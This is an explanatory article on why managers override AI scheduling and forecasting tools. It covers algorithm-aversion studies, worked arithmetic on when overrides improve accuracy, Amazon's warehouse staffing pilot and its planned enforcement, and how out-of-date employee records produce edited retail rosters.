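# Why staff override AI scheduling and prediction systems, and what follows for accuracy and oversight

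## How advisory AI tools work and what an override is

An *advisory tool* is software that recommends a decision or gives a prediction and leaves the final choice to a person. Warehouses and shops use such tools to forecast demand and draft staff rosters, and retailers also use them to set prices and allocate stock to branches. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, and child protection agencies use them to score the risk in a report about a family. An *override* is any decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, whether the person enters it in the system or makes it outside the system.

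Researchers were comparing human judgment with formulas before this software existed. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical rules beat human judges. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount this history in *Algorithm Aversion* and try to explain why people often choose human forecasts over more accurate statistical ones. The record suggests that overriding an algorithm can be a mistake, but an average doesn't settle cases where a person knows something the software doesn't, such as when a store manager changes a computer-drafted roster because roadworks will block the street on Saturday.

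The tools are common. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about "algorithmic management", meaning software that fully or partly automates tasks managers used to do. According to a follow-up brief, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US managers said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. "Allocate work schedules" is first on the survey's list of 15 uses. In every country, high cost was the most common reason firms didn't have such tools, and staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States.

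The OECD's broad definition raises its totals. It includes software that only collects data about workers, and many of the tools contain no AI. *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports smaller numbers for a narrower question: 10% of sampled workers in Germany and 20% in Spain receive their shifts or working time through a digital device. None of these figures measures how often managers follow the software's recommendations.

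### From sales data to a roster

A supermarket might use scheduling software to plan its staffing for a Saturday. The software starts with till records for the past two years, the calendar of holidays and promotions, and the weather forecast. A forecasting model uses these to estimate the number of customers for each hour, say 240 between noon and one o'clock. The software then applies the retailer's own work standard to calculate how many staff are needed. If one cashier serves 40 customers an hour, the shop needs six cashiers for that hour. Repeating the calculation for every hour and every department gives a curve of staff needed across the day.

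An optimiser, which is a program that searches a very large number of possible rosters for the cheapest acceptable one, fits shifts and names to that curve. It has to respect contracts, rest periods, skills and the hours people say they can work. Within those limits it minimises a total such as

wages + (penalty × hours of shortfall),

where a shortfall is an hour in which the roster has one person fewer than the curve requires. Somebody at head office chose the penalty. A low one produces thin rosters and long queues, and a high one leaves people standing about on quiet afternoons. So the draft that reaches the store manager's screen on Tuesday already contains a judgement about how much a queue matters, and the manager may not share it.

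The manager can depart from the draft at several points, and the traces differ.

| Point of departure | What the manager does | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the forecast | Raises the noon figure from 240 to 320 because of a street fair | A changed input, then an accepted roster |
| Edit the roster | Swaps names or adds a shift | An edit, perhaps with a reason |
| Ignore the draft | Publishes last month's roster again | A recommendation that nobody used |
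| Switch the tool off | Turns off automatic scheduling for the bakery | No recommendation |
| Work around it | Accepts the draft, then phones two more people to come in | Full agreement |

A manager can also enter false availability for an employee so that the optimiser produces the roster the manager wants. *Adherence* is the share of recommendations that staff follow. A firm that counts only on-screen edits as overrides will overstate adherence, because it will count workarounds like this one as recommendations followed.

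The employer decides how much discretion the manager has. *Enforcement* is a system setting that limits or removes a person's power to depart from the recommendation, such as a cap on changes, a required reason or a locked roster. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible arrangements into automation, adjustable automation and augmentation. The same forecasting model can be used in any of them, which is one reason it is hard to tell who decides the roster just from knowing that a company uses AI scheduling.

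### When an override helps

Overrides improve results only if staff are more accurate than the tool on the cases they override. People often confuse accuracy on those cases with accuracy on all cases when they argue about overriding.

Suppose the tool is right on 80 of 100 decisions, where "right" means close enough to what the day needed, so the tool's staffing number and the manager's can both be right. A manager who is right 70% of the time overrides 30 of the 100. If those 30 fall at random, the tool would have been right on 24 of them, and the manager is right on 21. The tool is right on 56 of the 70 decisions the manager left alone, so the total is 77, slightly worse than the 80 without overrides.

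Now suppose the tool was wrong in 18 of the 30 cases. Only two of its 20 errors remain among the other 70 decisions, so 68 of those are right. The manager, still 70% accurate, is again right on 21 of the 30, which brings the total to 89. That is nine more than the tool would get right alone, because the manager, though less accurate than the tool overall, chose well when to override it.

Overrides change the number of right decisions by *n* × (*p* − *t*), where *n* is the number of overrides, *p* the person's accuracy on those cases and *t* the tool's accuracy on the same cases. If the manager overrides at random, the change is 30 × (0.7 − 0.8), or minus three. If 18 of the 30 overridden cases are tool errors, the change is 30 × (0.7 − 0.4), or plus nine. The manager breaks even when nine of the 30 are tool errors. Random overrides would include about six, so the manager has to be modestly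 better than chance at spotting the tool's errors to break even.

Yes-or-no decisions are less forgiving. If the only options are to raise an alarm or not, every override either corrects an error or creates one. With a tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases, 30 random overrides would leave 62 right decisions, while 30 that catch 18 errors would leave 86. The manager breaks even when half of the overrides correct tool errors.

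The best reason to expect a person to find the tool's errors is *private information*, something relevant that the person on the spot knows and the tool's data do not contain, such as the street fair. People sometimes misjudge whether they have it. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an older summary of research at the German logistics university KLU, describes supply chain planners who adjusted roughly 5% of AI-generated forecasts. Only half of their adjustments improved the result. Planners tended to overcompensate for things like weather or a discount, which were relevant but which the system had already taken into account.

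*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, summarises three demand-prediction experiments in which Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a mechanism for this, called naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights every time, whether or not they know something about the case that the algorithm doesn't. They therefore rely on the tool too much when they have valuable information it lacks, and too little when they don't. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm uses reduced the problem, presumably because it let them see what they knew that the algorithm didn't.

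### Algorithm aversion and what later work did to it

*Algorithm aversion* means avoiding an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does better than the person. It differs from *status quo bias*, which means keeping the old way of deciding just because it is the old way. The opposite error is *automation bias*, which means following a tool's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. An edited roster can look the same in a firm's records whether the manager was averse to the algorithm, acted out of habit, or knew about a street fair that the tool hadn't accounted for.

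The experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name are more than ten years old and used simple statistical models. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five, with final samples between 206 and 1,036 people. In three, laboratory participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done, using data such as test scores and interview quality. In the other two, people recruited online ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The model used the same information that participants received. Before the rounds that paid a bonus, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's (their own or, in one experiment, another participant's) would determine their pay.

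Before choosing whether to bet on the model or the human, participants saw the model's results, the human's, both, or neither. Human forecasters produced more error than the model throughout, by 15–29% on the MBA task and 90–97% on the airline task. People who saw both perform were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 610 of these 741 people saw it win. When the comparison included only people who had seen the model win, the effect was still statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the test. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in every experiment, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

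People may have avoided the model partly because they expected far too much of it. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no results guessed that the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only six perfectly. Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, points instead to appetite for risk. People accept a greater chance of a very bad forecast in return for a greater chance of a very good one. This explanation fits poorly with the 2015 data, in which participants thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right and still avoided it.

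The design limits how far its findings apply to workplaces, because the choice was all or nothing and participants had no private information, so leaving the model could hardly ever be wise. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, in print 2018) relaxed the all-or-nothing choice in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They told 288 laboratory participants that a model for predicting school students' mathematics percentiles was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share of participants who chose to use the model was 32% when they could not change its forecasts, 73% when they could change 10 of the 20, and 76% when they could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

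A second experiment, with 816 people online, tightened the limit on adjustments. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. Among those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%, so the size of the allowance made little difference. Participants did not use their full allowance on average. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5.0, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3. Participants with some control also made smaller errors than those without any, because more of them used the model. For an employer, this suggests that permitting an override is not always a loss, since staff may need a small right to override before they will use the tool for everything else.

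*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. It measured "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 156.5 has a weight of 0.5. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. The researchers then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, but attributed it either to an algorithm or to other people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. In another experiment, which used the airline task, 88% preferred to base their bonus on the algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of one such experiment, and the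 academics predicted aversion to the algorithm.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues tested people who had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in the 2015 experiments too, people without that experience mostly favoured the model or were indifferent. Staff who use a scheduling tool every week, by contrast, constantly see its errors. They also resemble the professionals in the 2019 paper more than its other participants. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, and were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy result is weak evidence because it rests on three forecasts. Still, the study suggests that some of what employers call distrust of AI is experienced people's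 ordinary reluctance to take advice.

In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 field observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. Users cut forecasts that ran too high, raised those that ran too low, and made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. They reacted more strongly to poor performance from a system labeled AI than to identical performance from a traditional model.

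The paper attributes the stronger reaction to disappointed expectations, like those of the people who thought a model would rank 30 states perfectly. The system and its label changed together at the retailer, so only the laboratory experiments can separate the effect of the word "AI" from the effect of the new software. The shrinking adjustments matter more for the larger dispute, because planners who simply disliked algorithms would have kept correcting a good one as heavily as a bad one.

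McKinley and colleagues recommend that planners be trained to step in when they know of a special event that the system has missed, such as a supplier strike, a weather event or a competitor's supply problems. KLU also lists weather, but as something planners adjusted for when the forecast had already included it. The same information can be known only to planners at one company and already be in the forecast at another, and planners can only tell which if somebody has told them what the software uses.

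### Three ways overriding can be a governance failure

Governance here means an organisation's ability to control how its staff use a tool and to answer for the results. The simplest objection to overriding is that it removes the tool's benefit. An employer that bought the software because it made 80 right decisions in 100 gets 77 after overrides, and also pays managers for the time they spend making them. Rebekah Brau, who co-wrote the 2026 study, warns that unstable adjustments have knock-on effects in supply chains, making stock levels swing, raising inventory costs and leaving shelves empty.

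Overriding also means that the system in use is no longer the one tested. A vendor or an internal team typically tests the software alone on past data and reports a figure such as 80% accuracy. In the shop, a manager works with the software, and the two together may be 77% or 89% accurate. Similarly, a check that the optimiser shares out weekend shifts fairly covers only the rosters it drafts, which managers may change before publishing. Later measurement can't easily solve this problem, because once a manager has changed a roster, nobody sees how the original would have turned out.

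The remaining complaint is that nobody can say who decided. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) studied an arrangement in which an AI system forecasts demand, a planner accepts or revises the forecast, and a supervisor picks the final version. If the shelves are empty on Saturday, the planner can blame the forecast and the supervisor can blame the planner, while nobody mentions the person who set the penalty for shortfalls. In the OECD survey, unclear accountability after a wrong decision was the most common concern among managers who use algorithmic management tools, at 28%. An *override log* records each override, who made it, the reason given and the outcome. It shows who made the decisions that people enter in the system, but it misses those made outside it, such as a phone call to bring in two extra cashiers.

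### The case for blaming the deployment

Critics of this account say the failure happens earlier, when the employer deploys a tool that staff have good reason to doubt. *Human oversight* means that a person can understand, question, correct or stop an AI system, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. A manager who corrects a bad roster is exercising this oversight. The critics argue that if managers correct half the rosters, the employer should check the quality of the rosters before it questions the managers' decisions.

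There is decent evidence that staff can have good reasons to override an algorithm. *Management Science*'s *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* cites earlier research in which users deviated because they thought the algorithm left out relevant costs or information, as well as research that attributes deviations to behavioural biases. It also describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues on loan applications, in which evaluators and algorithms working together did better than either alone in all four set-ups. The gain depended on disagreement, since a person who always agrees with the algorithm adds nothing to it, and it grew when evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a signal to override. It also seems reasonable to hesitate over a roster that nobody can explain, and in the OECD survey 27% of managers who use the tools reported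 that they, or others at their workplace, could not follow the logic of a decision or recommendation.

Staff doubts are poor evidence about the tool. Participants in the 2015 experiments had the same data as a better forecaster and saw it perform better, but still stopped using it. KLU's planners had reasons for their changes and were right about half the time. The override rate doesn't show whether doubts are justified either. Both managers in the worked example override 30 decisions in 100, an adherence of 70%, but one manager's overrides reduce the number of right decisions by three, while the other's increase it by nine.

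## Amazon's warehouse staffing software

In June and July 2026, Business Insider published two reports, based on internal planning documents and Slack messages, about software that Amazon is testing to help decide where warehouse staff work during a shift. Some managers kept overriding the software because they thought it misjudged conditions in their buildings. Amazon's planners concluded that the overrides were stopping the software from working, and planned to restrict them. Amazon says the premise of the reporting is wrong. It has not published how often managers in the pilot followed the software.

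### What the tools do

Staff in a large Amazon warehouse receive goods, stow them on shelves, pick the items customers order, pack them and load the packages into carts. An older Amazon job advertisement on the recruitment site Hired describes the aim as "balanced flow", in which each step passes on work at the rate the next step can handle. If pickers send 1,000 items an hour to packers who can handle 800, then 200 items pile up every hour. Moving some pickers to packing shortens the queue without adding to the wage bill.

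Managers used to decide these moves based on experience and knowledge of the building. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the July report, Amazon now has three tools that do parts of the job. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans. Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving people between areas. Right Link Station automatically tracks and records sign-ins by employees in support roles.

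The June report was about Full Facility Load Balancing. According to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the tool forecasts package volumes and other signs of workload, and recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes. When one area is overstaffed and another is short of people, it flags workers to move. The pilot focuses on Container Build, where workers load packages into outbound carts, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon hoped to bring the tool to every robotics-enabled fulfilment centre it runs in North America within the year.

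Amazon's planners modelled savings of $193 million and nearly 7 million labour hours a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the dollar figure appears to be the saved hours multiplied by hourly labour cost. Amazon says the numbers are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models, not measured productivity. The planners presumably assumed that managers would make the moves the software recommends. If so, every override counts against the projected saving, even one that prevents a late delivery.

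### What the managers objected to

Several managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume by recommending staff cuts that did not fit what was happening on the floor.

A three-minute cycle could produce this fault because counts over such short periods vary a lot by chance. Suppose 600 packages an hour reach a station, each at a random moment. A three-minute window then contains 30 packages on average, and chance typically moves that number up or down by five or six, or about 18%. Over a whole hour, chance moves the total by about 24 packages, or 4%. Software that responded to every three-minute count would therefore often treat random variation as a slowdown, unless it averaged over longer periods or gave more weight to its forecast. Each unnecessary move also wastes time, because the worker has to walk to another area and may have to walk back.

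Managers also told Amazon that the software pulled people away from urgent work and did not let managers reassign idle workers. Some employees could not take on new tasks while different systems synchronised. One manager complained that automated staffing changes had left packages circulating through the building instead of going through on the first pass, and wanted the system turned off until somebody fixed it. Engineers can check such complaints against the warehouse's records. If packages did circulate more often after the staffing changes, the managers had found a defect, and their attitude to algorithms does little to explain their complaints.

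Another objection was about differences between workers. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a manager who asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is 6 foot 3 and weighs 250 pounds, is "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds. This may be useful private information, since workers can differ even when a staffing plan counts each as one. It may also be a guess from age and build. Amazon already measures how fast individuals work in many jobs, and those measurements would be a fairer basis for the decision than a manager's impression of who looks quick.

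Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own area, to protect its productivity or because they believed it needed more staff than the software recommended. A manager who answers for one department gains little by lending workers to another, even when the whole building would benefit, and a better forecast would not change that. Paul Drecksler, who edits Shopifreaks, adds that it is hard to get managers to trust software's decisions while holding them accountable for the results, and that they may suspect the software will eventually take their jobs. This is his own interpretation, but the point about accountability fits managers who refuse to give up staff.

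Managers may also have too many workers to know each one well. BloombergQuint, citing US labour statistics, reports that a logistics warehouse manager supervised about 10 workers in 2012, and that by 2020 there were almost twice as many frontline workers per supervisor. A manager with nearly 20 workers has less time to notice who is struggling, which makes software that can track the whole warehouse more useful.

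### Hidden hours

Some managers ignored the recommendations, and others asked engineers to switch off the automation. In an internal document, Amazon acknowledged that some warehouses assigned too many people, edited time records by hand to "hide" hours, and used gaps in the system to get around its rules. Hidden hours were worked but are no longer recorded under the department that used them.

The practice is older than the 2026 reports. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, describe two years of research among workers at Amazon fulfilment centres. Between September 2020 and June 2022 Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers, and she interviewed 16 people from 16 different centres in 12 US states. One worker told her that managers often hide hours to avoid a poor figure for throughput per hour, which is

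total volume ÷ total hours.

If a department handles 12,000 packages in 100 hours, its throughput is 120 an hour. If managers leave ten of those hours off the record, the recorded throughput rises to 133. The claim that managers do this comes from one worker, and none of the 16 interviewees was a manager. But it matches what Amazon later wrote, and it suggests that managers were hiding hours to satisfy a productivity measure, not only to resist an algorithm.

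Hidden hours do more damage than an override entered on screen because they corrupt the data. Suppose staffing software learned from the record that this department handles 133 packages an hour. For the next 12,000 packages, it would recommend 90 hours of work when the department needs 100. The manager would have to find another ten hours and again have a reason to hide them. Workers also distort the record. Cheon and Erickson describe "tricks" that make people appear to work faster than they do, which would push the software towards recommending too few staff.

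However, some manual edits correct the record. Workers told Cheon that scanners logged them out without warning, and that a stopped conveyor belt could lower their measured productivity. When the system records a gap of more than a few minutes between scans, the worker has to explain it, and a manager decides whether to clear it. One interviewee said that more than two hours of such gaps would mean instant dismissal. "Indirect" work, such as restocking stations, leaves no scans, so somebody has to enter it by hand. Right Link Station appears to automate some of this data entry. Until a tool like it works reliably, a rule against editing time records would stop managers from hiding hours, but also from correcting errors that could get a worker fired.

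### The enforcement trial and Amazon's reply

Amazon's planners argued that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best models unless the system enforced limits. This diagnosis of status quo bias could be correct for managers who hoard staff, but it does not address the managers who reported that packages were going round in circles.

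Shortly after the first test of enforcement began, a warehouse manager asked on Slack for somebody to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, an Amazon product manager replied that the team would switch enforcement off for the time being. Other managers repeatedly asked Amazon to disable the automatic staffing controls or let each site's leaders do so.

The planners still intended to enforce the software's recommendations. Shopifreaks quotes the sentence "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026" from one document. According to IT之家, Amazon would first track manual changes more closely and then limit how far managers could depart from the recommendations. The planned measures of success for 2026 included fewer manual interventions in staffing. That is a poor measure of the software's quality, since Amazon could reach the target by blocking manual changes.

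Amazon disputes this account in a reply that a spokesperson sent to Business Insider before the July report appeared. The company says it is testing the technology at a small number of US sites to help managers adjust staffing as package volumes change. According to Amazon, the software gives managers better information and is meant to make staffing more consistent, not to replace their judgement, and managers remain responsible for the final decision. Amazon says some of the material came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations from the pilot and does not describe how the system works now. It also says the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

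The spokesperson also said that the Slack channel included only a few managers and was meant to collect constructive feedback during the pilot. Amazon said that it continually refines the algorithm's logic, which takes time and testing, and that broad conclusions are premature. It described the pilot as a way to learn what works for employees and what does not. It will use test results and employees' feedback to improve the system before any wider rollout, and its rollout plans may change. The spokesperson added that managers plan staffing levels using years of experience with shopping patterns, but that conditions always vary.

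Parts of this reply are persuasive. A channel set up to collect feedback will attract complaints, and reports from a few managers cannot show how common a problem is. The reply and the documents are also consistent about who has the final say, since managers can have it today while planners hope to restrict it later. But Amazon's own staff acknowledged the hidden hours, and the quoted goal is evidence of the company's intentions whatever the size of the pilot. It is unclear whether Amazon still holds to the plan. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which retold the story in August 2026, still described stricter controls as something Amazon intended to introduce.

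### Whether accuracy can be measured without enforcement

The planners had another argument for enforcement. Without it, they wrote, nobody can truly measure how accurate the algorithm is.

Checking only the shifts on which managers accepted the tool's recommendation can distort its measured accuracy. In the earlier example, managers overrode the tool on 30 of 100 shifts and caught 18 of its 20 errors. If Amazon's tool and managers performed the same way, the tool would appear 97% accurate on the 70 accepted shifts, although it was 80% accurate overall. The size and direction of the distortion depend on how well managers choose which recommendations to override.

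| Tool errors among the 30 overridden shifts | Tool errors left among the 70 accepted shifts | Tool's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 97% |
| 6 (overrides at random) | 14 | 80% |
| 2 | 18 | 74% |

Amazon would not know which row applied. If it saw only that the tool was right on 68 of the 70 accepted shifts, it could put the tool's overall accuracy anywhere from 68%, if the tool was wrong on all 30 overridden shifts, to 98%, if it was right on all of them.

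Overstaffing makes the problem worse. If the tool recommends 20 people, the manager keeps 24, and every package leaves on time, nobody can tell whether 20 would have been enough. If packages leave late even with 24, 20 would almost certainly have been too few. So when managers add staff, the results can show that the tool was wrong but hardly ever that it was right. Records of idle time would help a little, but people tend to slow down when there is less to do, and the records are unreliable if managers hide hours.

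The planners' argument doesn't hold for forecasts, though. If the software predicts 9,000 packages between noon and three o'clock and 10,200 arrive, the forecast was about 12% too low, whatever the manager did with the staffing. Amazon can also test the complaint about brief dips without forcing anybody to follow the tool. It could count how often volume recovered within 15 minutes after the tool recommended cutting staff because of a fall in volume.

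Enforcing the software's recommendations measures the software alone, although Amazon says managers will keep making the final decisions. In the example, enforcement on all 100 shifts would reveal the tool's true accuracy of 80%, but the number of right decisions would fall to 80 from the 89 that managers and the tool reach together. The measurement would also fail if managers responded by hiding more hours. A manager who keeps 24 people but records 20 makes the tool's recommendation look sufficient when it was not.

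### Silent trials, random adherence and override logs

Amazon could measure accuracy with less disruption through a silent trial, in which the software runs on live data but managers do not see its recommendations. Managers staff the building as usual, and analysts later compare the software's forecasts with what happened and its recommendations with what managers did. Nobody has to follow a bad recommendation, and managers' decisions stay independent of the tool. This would be a sensible way to check whether the software overreacts to dips before it affects staffing. A silent trial can't show what would have happened if the building had followed the tool, so it can't answer the question about 20 and 24 people.

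The firm can answer that question only if managers follow the recommendation at least some of the time. Before each shift, it can show the manager the recommendation and have them write down the plan they would use. If the two plans differ, a random draw decides which one the shift follows.

In the example, managers disagree with the tool on 30 of 100 shifts. Suppose the draw assigns ten of those to the tool. The tool is right on 12 of the 30 disputed shifts, so on average it will be right on four of the ten. Scaled up to all 30, that gives 12 right decisions, and adding the 68 from the undisputed shifts gives 80. This is the true figure, and the firm has found it without enforcing the tool on every shift. The managers, who are right 70% of the time, would have been right on seven of the ten shifts, so the test loses about three right decisions, a third as many as full enforcement would.

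Ten disputed shifts are too few for a reliable estimate. With 100, the typical error from chance would be about five percentage points on the disputed shifts, or 1.5 points on the tool's overall accuracy. At ten draws for every 100 shifts, reaching 100 would take 1,000 shifts, or 50 days for ten warehouses running two shifts a day. Somewhat more shifts would be needed in practice because shifts in the same building resemble each other.

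Random assignment also avoids the difficulty with overstaffing. Analysts can compare average labour hours and late packages between the disputed shifts that followed the tool and those that followed the manager, without deciding what would have happened on any particular Saturday. They should assign whole shifts rather than single moves, because moving a worker at 10:03 changes the queue that the software measures at 10:06. They would also need to count late packages in the next shift, because a backlog can carry over.

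Managers in such a trial need a way to turn enforcement off when a shift is plainly going wrong. The manager who asked Amazon to turn it off was doing this informally. Analysts must still count shifts where enforcement was turned off as assigned to the tool. Dropping them would remove the shifts on which the tool did worst and make it falsely appear 97% accurate again. Analysts also need each manager's reason for turning it off, ideally on the same day.

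According to Amazon's account of its robotics, the company tries a new robot on one small part of the work at a single site, then on another part of the same site, and asks employees for feedback as it expands. A randomized trial of staffing recommendations could also expand in stages, starting with Container Build in a few buildings.

An override log is cheaper than either kind of trial, and Amazon already has most of one in another part of its business. Engineers writing for AWS, the company's cloud-computing arm, describe a platform for weekly staffing plans at more than 100 North American sort centres. It calculates 31 planning figures for each site for the next 13 weeks, including attendance, staff turnover and throughput per hour. On Tuesdays site staff review the figures and submit overrides, and the platform shows the projected effect before they submit. It approves small changes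 automatically and sends larger ones to a regional manager, who decides on Wednesday. Planners can also do a "dry run" that includes changes still awaiting approval.

Before the platform was introduced, managers agreed on overrides in video calls and nobody recorded them systematically. The platform now stores who changed each figure and when, the old and new values, and a reason code. The engineers report that planning time fell by 70%, from more than ten hours a week per planner to three or four, but they don't report whether overrides made the plans more accurate.

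Amazon could check whether managers' changes improve predictions by adding the outcome to each log entry. If the platform predicts 92% attendance, a site manager changes it to 88%, and 87% of staff turn up, the manager was closer. After a few hundred entries, analysts could see which reason codes usually accompany better predictions. Site managers might be right about local events and wrong about the weather, for example, and the firm could then approve changes for local events automatically and question those for weather. The log is less conclusive for staffing recommendations because it doesn't record what the rejected plan would have achieved. Analysts could still use it to find where managers and the software disagree most, and those cases are worth testing in a randomized trial.

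Amazon has treated departures from its software as useful data before. Its delivery drivers often leave the software's routes because they know where parking is easy, when traffic is bad and which stops go together. Amazon Science's *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models* describes a research competition, sponsored jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to build that knowledge into the routing models. Warehouse managers' knowledge, such as when a dip in volume will last only five minutes, could improve the staffing software in a similar way.

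The software can learn from managers' overrides only if managers record them honestly. A target for fewer manual interventions discourages this, because each recorded override adds to the number Amazon wants to reduce. A manager can avoid adding to that number by keeping the extra staff and hiding the hours.

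## AI-made shift schedules in shops and hospital wards

Amazon's software moves people during a shift, but most scheduling software drafts a roster days or weeks ahead, so managers have time to change it. Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, reviewed the websites of 38 such products and found features including demand forecasts, suggested shifts and alerts when a roster would break a rule. Research on shops mostly examines how managers' changes to the draft affect productivity, while research on hospital wards mostly examines whether nurses and ward managers accept the draft.

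### Store managers who change the schedule

Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo have studied these changes in shops. Their work first appeared as *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) and became the opening chapter of Kwon's Harvard dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024). The chapter examines how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. The dissertation's abstract doesn't give the size of the increase or identify which overrides help.

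Older experiments on algorithm aversion would lead an employer to expect a loss when managers edit AI-made rosters, so even the direction of the effect matters. Unlike the participants in those experiments, a store manager may have information the system lacks, and not only about demand. A manager who knows that two employees work badly together, or that one of them has an exam on Friday, can improve the roster even when the forecast is right. The benefit is hard to measure because managers who edit their rosters carefully may also run their shops better in other ways, and a study has to separate the two effects.

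Kwon has also worked on a more mundane reason for overrides, that the tool has wrong information about the staff. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, a study of Los Angeles, cites a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman, *The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools*. It also cites a 2026 version of the override study.

Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post from a company that sells scheduling software, is a less reliable source. It describes a Harvard write-up of research on 99 million shifts, in which managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of them. Indeavor doesn't name the researchers, and it blames the overrides on inaccurate data, the problem its own product is supposed to fix. Even if the figure is right, it may overstate how much managers disagree with the software, because one wrong record can force a manager to edit several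 shifts.

### How an out-of-date record becomes an edited roster

A good forecast doesn't help if the software has incorrect data about who can do the work. Workday's scheduling software, for example, assigns workers by availability, preferences and skills. Such a system usually gets sales data automatically from the tills, but someone has to enter any change in a worker's availability.

Suppose Maria, who works in a supermarket, tells her manager that she now has a college class on Thursday evenings. The manager remembers, but nobody updates her record, so the optimiser still counts her as free and gives her the Thursday shift from five to nine.

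The manager reads the draft, takes Maria off that shift and gives it to Tom. But Tom is due to open the shop at six on Friday morning, so he would have only nine hours between shifts, and the retailer requires eleven. The manager therefore gives Tom's Friday shift to Aisha. Aisha now has too many hours that week, so the manager gives her Saturday shift to Maria, who has too few. One wrong record has led to three edited shifts, and the same thing will happen next week unless somebody corrects the record.

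In a shop with 25 employees who each work four shifts a week, five records with errors like Maria's would produce 15 edits in 100 shifts. Adherence would be 85% even if the forecast was perfect and the optimiser found the best roster for the data it had. Reaching 84 edits this way would take 28 such errors, more than one per employee. A retailer with an override rate that high probably has other problems too, or has managers who find a few errors in a draft and then rebuild the whole roster.

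Records of skills go out of date too, and the consequences depend on the direction of the error.

| What the record shows | What is true | What the draft does | Does the manager notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is free on Thursdays | She has a class | Gives her a shift she can't work | Yes, if the manager remembers the class |
| Tom can run the bakery oven | His certificate has lapsed | Leaves the bakery without a qualified person | Perhaps only on the day |
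| Aisha can't work the tills | She finished her training in August | Pays Tom overtime for a shift she could cover | Rarely, because the roster works |

Managers have to correct an impossible roster, but they can easily miss a wasteful one. An override log will therefore show many of the errors in which the software overestimates what staff can do, and few in which it underestimates them. Indeavor also describes cases where absences are kept in a separate system, so the scheduling software counts people who are off sick as available.

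A manager in a hurry will often fix the roster but not the employee's availability record, since moving a shift takes a minute and changing the record may require a request to another department. Managers also create some of the wrong records themselves, by entering false availability to get the roster they want one week and not correcting it afterward. Locking the roster would make the problem worse, because a manager could not move an employee's shift even if she had told them it clashed with a class.

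Correcting a schedule can cost more after it has been posted. Lynn and colleagues describe the Fair Workweek laws that several US cities and one state have adopted since 2015. These generally require employers to post schedules two weeks ahead and to pay affected workers extra for later changes, unless the workers agree to the change in writing. A manager who notices Maria's class before posting the roster can fix it at no cost, but may have to pay Tom and Aisha extra if the fix comes the day before.

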